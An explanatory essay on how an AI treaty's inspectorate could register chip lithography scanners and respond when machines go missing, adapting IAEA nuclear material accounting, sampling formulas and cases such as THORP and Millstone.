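# Resolving missing or unaccounted lithography tools in a treaty registry

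## What is a lithography registry, and when is a machine missing?

A lithography registry would list the machines that print computer chips, with each one's serial number, owner and location. The inspectorate, the technical body of a treaty that limits AI development, would keep the registry and send people to check it. Suppose an inspector arrives at a chip factory to confirm one serial number and finds an empty bay where the registry lists a working machine. The plant manager says that a dealer collected it in the spring and that the paperwork is late. That may be true, or he may be hiding that it became the first machine in an undeclared chip plant. The inspectorate needs a rule for deciding how hard to press him.

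No lithography registry exists, nor does a treaty that would create one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest draft. It proposes a model agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. The draft covers chips in far more detail than the machines that make them, so most rules for missing machines have to be adapted from older regimes, especially nuclear inspection.

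### Why a treaty would count scanners

A lithography tool, or scanner, projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, describes the process in the *Strategic report* section of its 2025 annual report. The factory first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer. The scanner sends light through a mask that carries the pattern, or reflects light off it, then shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer. It exposes one patch, shifts the wafer slightly and exposes the next. Baking, developing and etching then fix the pattern in the material. The factory repeats this cycle for every layer of the chip, and a wafer can take up to six months to finish.

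A treaty on AI needs something physical to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* for tracking AI chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training let many sites work as one. But the chips pass through a short chain of specialised suppliers. Lithography scanners are near the start of that chain, where there are the fewest suppliers.

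Another reason is that manufacturing capacity can yield chips for many years, while AI chips themselves typically last only a few, as Scher and colleagues point out. A lost scanner can therefore keep adding to the number of unaccounted-for chips, provided its holder also has the deposition, etching, measuring and packaging equipment that a chip factory needs. That requirement limits what one can conclude from a missing scanner. So does the fact that the same machines print chips for phones and cars, which means that most entries in a registry would belong to businesses with no connection to AI.

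### Three classes of tool

Scanners differ enormously in what they can print. The Rayleigh criterion, a standard formula in optics, gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k1, which covers everything else in the optics and the process, cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a fair working value.

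An EUV tool uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). With an NA of 0.33, the formula gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the minimum at 13 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.32, so the 0.3 used here is slightly optimistic. A newer "high-NA" model has an NA of 0.55, for which the formula gives about 7 nm. ASML is the only company that makes EUV tools. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says each tool costs $150–400 million and has more than 100,000 parts.

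An immersion DUV tool uses deep ultraviolet light at 193 nm and keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the NA to 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of 43 nm. Chipmakers can get below that by multi-patterning, or splitting one dense layer into several exposures. Ideally, two exposures reduce the half-pitch to 21 nm and four reduce it to 11 nm, on par with a single EUV exposure. A registry would therefore have to cover immersion DUV tools as well as EUV tools. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC sold chips of the "7 nm" generation in 2022 without any EUV machines. (Such generation names no longer measure any feature on the chip.) However, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese plants need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC needs with EUV, and they cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process.

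An i-line tool uses 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. With an NA of 0.65, the half-pitch is 168 nm, and even a perfect fourfold split would reach only 42 nm, roughly what an immersion tool prints in one pass. These machines make mature chips and the coarse layers of newer ones. They also have some relevance to AI hardware, since ASML shipped an i-line scanner in 2025 for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one module. Two more classes, dry tools at 248 nm and at 193 nm, fall between i-line and immersion, and a registry would have to decide where they belong.

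### How many machines there are

Worldwide, 314 EUV machines are running and 26 have been retired, according to a Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯* (2026). For the other classes of machine, sales figures have to substitute for a count.

ASML's *Financial performance* reports 374 DUV systems sold in 2024 and 279 in 2025. An investor data page, Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, breaks the 2024 figure down into 129 immersion tools, 28 dry 193 nm tools, 152 at 248 nm and 65 i-line tools. Ten years of immersion sales at the 2024 rate would come to about 1,300 machines. ASML accounts for about 90 percent of shipments, so including other makers would raise the total to about 1,400. Sales varied from year to year, so this method can only narrow the total to between 1,000 and 2,000. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, China alone has several hundred.

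The i-line figure is even less certain. ASML states that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. If it had sold 65 i-line tools in each of those years, about 1,850 would be in use today. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon have also sold i-line tools for decades, so a total in the thousands is a reasonable guess.

| Class | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | ASML sales, 2024 | Machines in use |
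|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 44 | 314 (凤凰网) |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 129 | 1,000–2,000 (rough estimate) |
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.65 | 168 nm | 65 | thousands (rough estimate) |

These numbers change. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 EUV tools with a numerical aperture of 0.33 and 130 immersion tools, and planned to raise both by 30 percent in 2027. Used machines also change owners. ASML sold 17 in the first half of 2026, and many of its customers resell those they no longer need.

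An EUV registry could start from one manufacturer's records, but an i-line registry would start from thousands of declarations by owners, some of whom hold old, third-hand machines. Many of the i-line registry's early gaps would be mistakes in that starting list.

### Book inventory, physical inventory and discrepancy

The book inventory is the last agreed count of machines, plus recorded arrivals, minus recorded departures. The physical inventory is what people find when they walk through the plant and identify each machine. A discrepancy is any difference between the two, including a machine whose identity or condition does not match its record.

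A plant that begins the year with 40 scanners on the books, receives three, sells two and scraps one still has a book inventory of 40. If inspectors find 39, one machine is missing. But if one of those 39 has a serial number that isn't in the registry, only 38 machines match their entries, so two listed scanners are missing and one unlisted scanner is present. A head count would show only a shortfall of one, so the registry has to match serial numbers as well as totals.

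Neither Scher and colleagues nor the other proposals discussed below sort discrepancies into kinds. Ordinary stocktaking practice, applied to scanners, suggests five.

The simplest case is an empty bay, where nobody can find the machine. The plant and national totals both fall by one. Undocumented scrapping, theft, or a secret transfer would each produce this result.

A machine may instead turn up elsewhere, perhaps at a sister plant or in a dealer's warehouse. The records for two sites are then wrong, although the national total is right. This is usually a reporting failure, but inspectors still don't know what the machine did while it was unaccounted for. Inspectors who visit two plants a month apart could also count the same scanner twice if it is moved between visits. Scher and colleagues foresee a similar trick with small stocks of chips and forbid parties to rotate them among sites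 to defeat monitoring.

In a wrong-identity case, there is a machine in the bay, but its serial number does not match the registry. A refurbisher may have replaced the data plate. ASML also sells field upgrades that turn older systems into improved models, so a model name in the registry can go out of date without any machine moving. The worrying case is substitution, where an old i-line tool replaces an immersion tool and the total number of machines stays the same.

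A stripped machine has the right frame and the right number but lacks its lens, its laser or its wafer stage. Again, the explanation may be innocent, because the industry routinely reuses parts. ASML puts the reuse rate for parts returned from the field and the factory at 90 percent. Fedasiuk and Torres call smuggling a scanner in pieces a real risk, though far slower and more difficult than buying a complete machine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. If the same rule applied to scanners, the registry would still count a stripped machine as a complete one.

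The last kind is an alleged machine that was never in the registry. A recent example, outside any treaty, comes from *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), which reported that the US commerce secretary had told ASML executives that an EUV system could be operating in China. The company denied it. Such an allegation can be true even if every listed scanner is in its bay, with the right number and all its parts.

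Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is as stated, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Counting machines against a list tests whether the list is correct. It helps show whether the list is complete only if someone can also establish how many machines were ever built. The number built, minus the number destroyed, should then equal the number declared. This calculation is feasible for EUV tools, because there is one manufacturer and a few hundred machines. It probably is not feasible for i-line tools, which several manufacturers have made and which have been resold for decades.

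### The 2025 draft and missing equipment

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of chip production from fabrication to installation. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspectorate, coordinates the monitoring of plants that make or could make AI chips, and of key inputs to production. The article's notes list EUV machines as one such input. A plant that cannot be monitored must stop producing AI chips. If a monitored plant closes or changes its purpose, the body oversees the process before the monitoring duty ends.

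The article also bars parties from selling or transferring AI chip manufacturing equipment unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transfer. Transfers between parties need a consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which weighs the risk that the recipient will divert the machine or leave the agreement. Transfers to buyers outside the agreement face a presumption of denial. The rules are looser for AI chips themselves, with a presumption of approval for transfers between parties.

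Under these terms, the dealer who emptied the bay in the spring needed permission if the scanner was covered, which is uncertain. Article II defines the equipment by its use. It covers anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, including lithography tools, and leaves a fuller list to an annex. An i-line tool that prints coarse layers of an AI chip is therefore covered, but the same model in a plant that makes car chips appears not to be, and Article VI leaves transfers of non-AI equipment between parties unrestricted. Fedasiuk and Torres criticise current export controls on similar grounds. They want regulators to classify scanners by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and overlay accuracy (how precisely one layer lands on another), because SMIC has used a tool designed for 28 nm chips to make 7 nm ones. A registry would need that kind of definition too,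 because otherwise an owner could take a machine off the list by using it to make other chips.

The draft does not say what happens when a scanner cannot be found. Article V requires each party to file a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and available serial numbers, and to update it at least every 90 days. But Article VI does not require parties to list the scanners they already own. A suspicious party would have to use the draft's general procedures for clarification and challenge inspection.

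*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a registry of machines. It proposes an international register of critical chipmaking equipment, with barcodes or radio tags on physical parts, audits and on-site inspections. The top tier includes EUV tools as well as key optics and lasers, which would help when a machine has been stripped for parts. The examples do not include immersion or i-line tools. The proposal also lists "mismatched inventories" as a violation that could lead to loss of access to regulated components, export controls or coordinated sanctions. It doesn't say how large a mismatch must be to count or how a mismatch can be explained, so a mistyped serial number and a missing EUV tool would both be violations. Another proposal, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compares chip registries to the material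 accountancy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have long had to work with accounts that do not exactly balance.

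## How do nuclear inspectors decide that a loss matters?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that no state is moving material from them into weapons. Much of this material is powder or liquid, so inspectors must weigh and sample it, and every measurement contains some error. If they treated each gap in the accounts as a theft, they would accuse almost every plant that handles material in bulk.

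The standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC 153), which negotiators drew up in 1970 and 1971, calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but puts no number on either term. Myron Kratzer, who represented the United States in the talks, said in a discussion among safeguards veterans that the negotiators left the numbers out because they did not yet know what they should be (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, 2005). An advisory committee spent much of the later 1970s working on the numbers.

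The IAEA (1985) described its choices as "technico-political judgement", since physics alone could not settle them. It had to choose how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, how often they should succeed (90 to 95 percent), and how often they may raise a false alarm (less than 5 percent).

Inspectors do not have to prove where missing material went. The agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA can report a loss without finding a bomb or a bomb factory.

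### The significant quantity

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as roughly the amount of material from which making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The SQ for plutonium is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the fissile isotope U-235, it is 25 kg of U-235. For low enriched uranium, which most power reactors use as fuel, it is 75 kg of U-235, the amount in about 1.9 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent. The SQ for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which contains about 71 kg of U-235.

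An SQ is a planning figure that inspectors use to decide how much checking to do. It differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction and which changes with the shape and density of the metal and with whatever surrounds it. The SQ allows for the material that a bomb-maker would lose while converting and machining it.

Suppose that a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To collect 8 kg, a thief would have to empty four. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of containers that inspectors should measure:

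n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to empty, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing every emptied container. With N = 100, D = 4 and β = 0.1, inspectors need to measure 44 containers chosen at random, which gives them about a 90 percent chance of measuring at least one of the four empty ones.

### Material unaccounted for

In a plant that dissolves, mixes and pours its material, inspectors need a balance sheet. The IAEA divides each plant into areas and calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF) in each area between one stocktaking and the next:

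MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF means that material seems to have gone missing, and a negative one means that the plant seems to have gained some. MUF should be zero for countable items, but the IAEA expects it to differ from zero for liquids and powders.

Take an invented plant that starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 395 kg and ends with 52 kg. The book inventory is 55 kg, so MUF is 3 kg. Whether that matters depends on how well the plant measures. Say that the typical error is 0.5 kg for each of the two inventories and 2 kg each for the receipts and the shipments. If these errors are independent of one another, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

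sigma-MUF = √(0.5² + 2² + 2² + 0.5²) = 2.9 kg

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF, or how far the result would typically stray from zero if nobody had taken anything. A MUF of 3 kg is about one sigma, which is unremarkable. Better instruments would lower sigma. Repeated measurements would also lower it, but only up to a point, because repetition averages out random errors and does not correct a scale that always reads slightly high.

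A thief can exploit this uncertainty in two ways. He can leave the records unaltered and hope that the loss looks like measurement error, a strategy the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Or he can falsify the records so that the material still seems to be there. In that case the plant's own MUF may look perfect, and inspectors will discover the loss only if they measure the containers themselves and compare their results with the declared figures.

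### What inspectors can miss at a large plant

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, explains how to set the alarm threshold. If nothing is missing, MUF will exceed 1.645 sigma only 5 percent of the time, so a threshold at that level keeps false alarms to 5 percent. But a real loss of exactly 1.645 sigma would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.29 sigma, which is 1.645 sigma above the threshold.

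These multiples become very large amounts at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. The IAEA expects such a plant to close its plutonium balance to within about 1 percent. If it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the figures are:

- sigma-MUF: 1 percent of 8,000 kg = 80 kg
- alarm threshold: 1.645 × 80 kg = 132 kg
- loss that inspectors would detect 95 percent of the time: 3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg, or 33 SQs

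A loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth, is only a tenth of a sigma here. It would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent, so an annual balance can barely detect it. Real plants come close to this size. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures imply about 8 kg of plutonium in each tonne of spent fuel, which would give about 6,400 kg a year at Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed for 800 tonnes of fuel a year.

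The IAEA acknowledged this problem in practice. Through the mid-1980s, its accounting goal for reprocessing plants was 8 kg or 3.3 percent of annual throughput, whichever was larger, which comes to 264 kg for the plant above. Inspectors still had some chance of catching a loss smaller than the goal, so the IAEA argued in 1985 that a goal above one SQ was not a failure. But at a plant this size, that chance is hardly better than the false alarm rate. The agency dropped this goal from the criteria it introduced in 1991.

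Inspectors could lower the threshold instead. Halving it would raise the chance of detecting a 132 kg loss to 79 percent, but the false alarm rate would rise to 21 percent. Each alarm means more work for inspectors and plant staff, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that people who investigate many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

Closing the balance every week or every day is more promising. Less material passes through the plant in a week than in a year, so the measurement error is smaller, and a long series of results can reveal a trend. Studies from the 1980s put the detection limit of this method at large plants between 15 and 30 kg, which is roughly a tenfold improvement but still two to four SQs.

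The plant also makes theft difficult. Early in the process, the liquid is highly radioactive and the plutonium is so dilute that a thief would need to draw off about 4,000 litres to get 8 kg. Near the end, 30 to 40 litres would be enough. Cameras, seals and checks of the pipework against the design drawings provide some of the assurance that the accounts cannot. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these measures important but found their contribution very hard to quantify.

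### How quickly inspectors need to know

The IAEA bases its timing on conversion time, the time it would take to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table lists estimated conversion times alongside the detection times that the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995.

| Material | SQ | Conversion time | Detection time goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
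| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the conversion and manufacturing plants and tested the processes, perhaps on dummy parts made from a substitute metal. They also assume that it has made, assembled and tested the non-nuclear components of the bomb. They include only the time needed to convert the material, not the time needed to transport it or assemble the weapon.

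For most countries this assumption is far too pessimistic. Rich Hooper, a former IAEA director, explained the reasoning in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion. If someone took spent fuel from a reactor, the agency could not rule out a secret reprocessing plant "on the other side of the hill", so it planned as if there were one. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Hooper said that where inspectors have some assurance that no secret plant exists, they can tie the timing of their checks less closely to conversion time.

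For metal, though, the goals allow more time than the assumption behind them implies. A state that had everything ready could convert stolen plutonium metal in ten days, but inspectors might not check for a month. The IAEA uses conversion time as an order-of-magnitude guide, and its inspection schedules also depend on staff and money.

The speed of the loss also matters. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes an SQ in a single action. A smaller amount can also count as abrupt if it is a large share of the plant's stock. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to an SQ over an accounting period, usually about a year. At the 8,000 kg plant, someone diverting 8 kg over a year would take about 22 grams a day from a daily flow of 22 kg.

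Inspectors need different methods to detect abrupt and protracted diversion. An abrupt diversion leaves a large gap, so a rough check will reveal it if the check comes soon. A protracted diversion leaves gaps too small to notice individually, so inspectors need precise measurements but have more time to make them. They also add up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods, since honest errors should partly cancel out while a steady loss keeps growing. Even so, a patient state can always spread the same theft over more years. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted this limit but saw some value in forcing such a state to go slowly.

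### Tokai and THORP

Japan's Tokai plant could process about 90 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain about 720 kg of plutonium at 8 kg per tonne. With the standard 1 percent uncertainty, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 24 kg, or three SQs. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Tokai's ability to detect the loss of one bomb's worth depended on the details of its accounting and on how much fuel it actually processed.

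In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed a plutonium shortfall at Tokai that had built up over about 25 years. Officials attributed it mainly to plutonium left in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the arriving fuel contained. Small errors in the same direction can add up to a shortfall like this even if no single year looks alarming.

At THORP, a larger reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, the missing material really had left the pipes, and about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* summarises the British regulator's findings, which put the contents of the liquid at about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The plutonium alone amounted to 20 SQs.

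Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the leak at Sellafield began before 28 August 2004. Operators found it on 20 April 2005. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), the difference between the material entering the plant and the material recovered was slightly outside the normal range in July and August 2004, but staff were not concerned. The leaking pipe probably broke completely in January 2005. A much larger difference appeared in March, which staff thought was a mistake in a complicated calculation. When another calculation in April confirmed that about 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, managers sent a camera into the cell.

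Staff had missed other warnings. Two samples taken from the cell's drainage sump, in November and February, contained uranium, but nobody seems to have acted on them. The sump's level gauge had set off more than 100 spurious alarms, of which operators investigated two. By April the gauge was showing a normal level. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when engineers reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. The operator finally learned of the loss from the accounts, which were slow to show it.

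The cause was metal fatigue. Designers had removed the blocks meant to stop a suspended tank from swaying, and its movement eventually broke the pipe that fed it. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* notes that the leaked liquid would have filled that tank three and a half times. None of it escaped from the cell, and the operator returned all of it to the plant's tanks and pipes in May 2005. The full explanation came about nine months after the first small discrepancy.

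THORP tested the plant's own accounting more than it tested the IAEA, whose safeguards there covered only the product store. But it gives some idea of how large a loss an annual balance can detect. If the plant had run at its full capacity of 1,200 tonnes a year with a 1 percent error, a plutonium loss of 160 kg would have been almost exactly at the alarm threshold, so the annual balance would have had about an even chance of detecting it.

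THORP's staff concluded that the paperwork was wrong because they believed so much material could not have escaped from a modern plant. That is usually a good guess. Up to 1985, the IAEA had found that most anomalies had innocent causes, such as recording or measurement errors. Its inspectors still had to find the cause of each one, and could carry out a special inspection, beyond their routine visits, if a state's information was inadequate. The factory manager who blames late paperwork for an empty scanner bay may also be right, but at THORP the same kind of explanation delayed the search.

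### Are the values too high?

The SQ values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are older than the IAEA's detection goals. In the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory discussion, Tom Shea, who worked on the goals at the agency, traced the values to a United Nations panel from around 1968. They have not changed since, although Shea pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb reportedly contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The American arms-control analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine have argued that the values are too high, because a skilled designer could make a nuclear explosive with less.

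Shea defended 8 kg by arguing that a state making its first bomb, without a proven design or outside help, would use more material than necessary and lose some in the process. Hooper added that the IAEA had several times asked the states with weapons expertise whether the numbers were still right, and that every reply it received was yes. He still called the SQ "largely arbitrary". The Nagasaki figure is hard to dismiss, since that bomb was one of the first ever made. Shea's case depends on how much material a newcomer would waste, and the states best able to estimate that have not published their reasoning.

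A lower SQ would make the most difference where inspectors check separate containers. In the store with 100 containers, cutting the SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would let a thief reach it by emptying only two, so inspectors would have to measure 69 containers instead of 44. The same cut would change very little at the 8,000 kg reprocessing plant, because inspectors there cannot reliably detect a loss of less than 263 kg.

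Kratzer's objection was different: he doubted that a state would build just one bomb, since testing it would leave none. He suggested that the SQ might vary by country, because one weapon could make a small state dangerous, while a large state would want either many weapons or none. The IAEA would find this difficult to adopt because its statute forbids discrimination against member states. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected serious resistance if the agency appeared to be deciding which governments to trust.

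## What changes when the missing thing is a machine that can be counted?

Nuclear fuel reaches a reactor as individually numbered metal assemblies and normally leaves in the same form, so inspectors can count it instead of weighing it. The IAEA calls such a site an item facility. Inspectors also read the numbers and check the assemblies for tampering. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for countable items, so the agency treats any other result as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. It applies its statistical test of MUF only to material in bulk.

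A chip factory, like a reactor, holds items that can be counted, so measurement error can't explain why it has 39 scanners when the record lists 40. The manager of a reprocessing plant could claim that a gap is within the normal uncertainty, but the manager of a chip factory can only claim that the record is wrong, which will quite often be true.

### Countable things still go missing

American power plants have lost track of nuclear fuel even though they could count it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes three cases: Millstone in Connecticut in 2000, and Vermont Yankee and Humboldt Bay in 2004. The missing pieces were rods, or segments of rods, that workers had taken out of fuel assemblies, and no plant had lost a whole assembly.

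Vermont Yankee found its pieces three months later, in the right pool but not where its records placed them. Millstone never found its two rods. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, Millstone's map of the pool first omitted the rods in 1980, but the plant did not report them missing until December 2000. The NRC thought it highly likely that they were still in the pool or buried at a licensed waste site.

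NRC rules required a physical inventory at least once a year but did not define what counted as one. Some plants identified assemblies by serial number, while others reviewed the paperwork in an office. The NRC had stopped its routine inspections of these accounts in 1988 because it thought nobody was likely to lose or steal such heavy, radioactive objects. A scanner is also large and heavy, so a treaty body could easily make the same assumption. To avoid Millstone's mistake, the treaty would have to require someone to read the serial number on each machine in person. It would also need rules for parts, since the US plants lost track of fuel only after taking it apart.

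### How a scanner's record goes wrong

Swapped serial plates are the simplest source of error. If a refurbisher builds one working scanner from two old ones, the registry needs a rule for which identity to keep. It could tie identity to a part that is hard to replace, such as the main lens, instead of a plate that anyone can unscrew. Upgrades cause a milder problem, because they can make the registry's description of a machine out of date. SlashGear's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Could Close The Gap In AI Race* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei are upgrading older ASML machines.

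When an owner scraps a machine without reporting it, the registry lists a machine that no longer exists. It is more dangerous when an owner reports a machine as scrapped but has sold it to a parts dealer. The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material only after determining that the material has been used up, diluted until it is useless for nuclear work, or made practically impossible to recover. By analogy, a scanner should stay in the registry until an inspector has seen that its key parts no longer work.

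When a machine is sold through a broker, it may sit in a dealer's warehouse for months between the seller's report of its departure and the buyer's report of its arrival. Nuclear inspectors handle such gaps by transit matching, in which they pair every reported shipment with a reported receipt. Twice a year they send states the results and ask about anything that needs following up. If the dealer who emptied the bay in the spring had reported his purchase, his receipt would have had no matching shipment, and someone could have telephoned the factory before the inspector arrived.

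Scher and Thiergart propose similar chain-of-custody records for AI chips, along with inventory audits and interviews with employees at chip plants. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that AI chips pass through many small resellers in many countries, and that people can forge documents. They expect document checks alone to work only against smugglers of low or moderate skill. Used scanners also pass through dealers, so the same caution probably applies to them.

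Owners also break machines up for parts. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese project had built a prototype EUV machine, partly from components of ASML's DUV and EUV systems. According to Heise's summary of the investigation, *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, the prototype had run since early 2025 but had not yet made working chips, and about 100 graduates were disassembling and reassembling ASML components to learn how they worked. Some parts came from used ASML, Nikon and Canon tools, often bought at auctions in China. A registry that listed only complete machines would stop tracking these parts once a dealer removed them. GAO recommended specific rules for loose fuel rods and fragments, and a scanner registry would need similar rules for lenses, mirrors, lasers and stages.

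### Ways to hide a missing machine, and ways to find out

Scanners can be counted, so someone who diverts one cannot blame the loss on measurement error. They have to falsify the records or change what the inspector sees. The IAEA's glossary lists several ways to do this at nuclear sites, and most of them would also work at a chip plant.

The first way to hide a machine is to falsify the records, by overstating what has left or omitting some of what has arrived. Suppose that a plant with 40 scanners reports one as scrapped and sends it to a secret site. The book inventory falls to 39, the inspector counts 39, and there is no discrepancy to investigate. A plant that never records the arrival of a new machine achieves the same result.

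Counting cannot reveal either trick, so the inspectorate needs records that the owner doesn't control. The manufacturer's sales ledger would show the delivery. Its service log would also help, because ASML's engineers help install the machines and maintain them regularly, as Heise notes. If a plant reported scrapping a scanner in March, an order for a new laser for it in June would suggest that the report was false. Service logs would help less with old i-line tools, which independent firms or the owner's staff may repair.

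A second method is to replace the missing item with a dummy. The glossary's example is a fake fuel assembly, but a recent case involves AI hardware. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), prosecutors allege that three men diverted AI servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a government inspection, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moved them onto the replicas. A surveillance camera filmed them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, and the law presumes the three men innocent.

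Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to look for tampered labels and to test whether the equipment works. For chips, they suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and then checking a chip's cryptographic identity while it is switched on. The equivalent for a scanner could be a test exposure, in which staff print a pattern of fine lines on a wafer and inspectors measure it. An empty casing would print nothing. An i-line tool disguised as an immersion tool would fail too, because its finest lines would be about four times too coarse. But a test exposure interrupts production, and a real machine under repair would also fail. Inspectors would probably read the serial number on every machine they visit and run the test on only a few.

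A third method is to borrow a machine from another site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA counters this by inspecting both sites at the same time or within a short period, so that nobody can show the same item twice. Where that would take too many people, it can use short-notice visits on random dates. For these visits, the operator regularly files data about what the plant holds and does, and he can't tailor it to a visit because he doesn't know when the next one will be.

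Borrowing a scanner is harder than borrowing a fuel assembly if inspectors insist on a test exposure, because the plant then has to install the machine as well as deliver it. Without the test, a scanner that has only been rolled into place might pass. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring chip owners to post a randomly chosen chip to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Nobody could do that with a scanner, but their idea of video checks would transfer well. The inspectorate could choose an hour and ask staff at many plants to walk to particular machines with a live camera, show the serial numbers and hold up a code they have just received. This would approximate a simultaneous count without sending inspectors everywhere. They rate video checks as less effective than visits, partly because AI can now fake a live feed, so inspectors would still have to visit some of the plants.

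Seals make all three methods harder. Some IAEA seals contain a battery-powered circuit that records each time someone opens them, while others rely on markings that are hard to copy. A seal across the casing would suit a scanner in storage but would be a nuisance on a working one, which engineers must open for maintenance. The agency sometimes seals heavy fuel containers to something immovable, which shows whether anyone has moved them. A seal between a scanner's frame and the factory floor would work the same way and leave the service panels free, but it would not show whether someone had removed the lens. When the IAEA finds a broken seal, it checks the item itself rather than treating the seal as proof of theft.

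The glossary also lists obstructing inspectors. At a chip plant, a few hours' delay at the gate could give staff time to change a label or fit a dummy.

### How many machines inspectors must check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as feasible for governments now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The inspectorate therefore needs to know the minimum number of machines it must check.

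It can use the sampling formula from the plutonium store:

number to check = N × (1 − b^(1/r))

N is now the number of machines on the list, r is the smallest number of missing machines that matters, and b is the largest chance of failure that the inspectorate will accept. If inspectors check a random fraction f of the list, each missing machine has a 1 − f chance of going undetected, so the chance that all r go undetected is about (1 − f)^r. Setting that equal to b gives the formula. For a 95 percent chance of success, b is 0.05.

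If even one missing tool matters among the 314 EUV tools in use, inspectors need to check nearly all of them. For a 95% chance of detecting it, they must check 314 × (1 − 0.05) = 298.3 tools, which rounds up to 299, so they might as well check all 314.

Another example is an invented stock of 2,000 i-line tools with a threshold of 20. The twentieth root of 0.05 is 0.861, so inspectors must check 2,000 × 0.139, or about 280 tools. This stock is more than six times as large as the previous one, yet it requires slightly fewer checks. It would require 1,900 checks with a threshold of one and about 60 with a threshold of 100.

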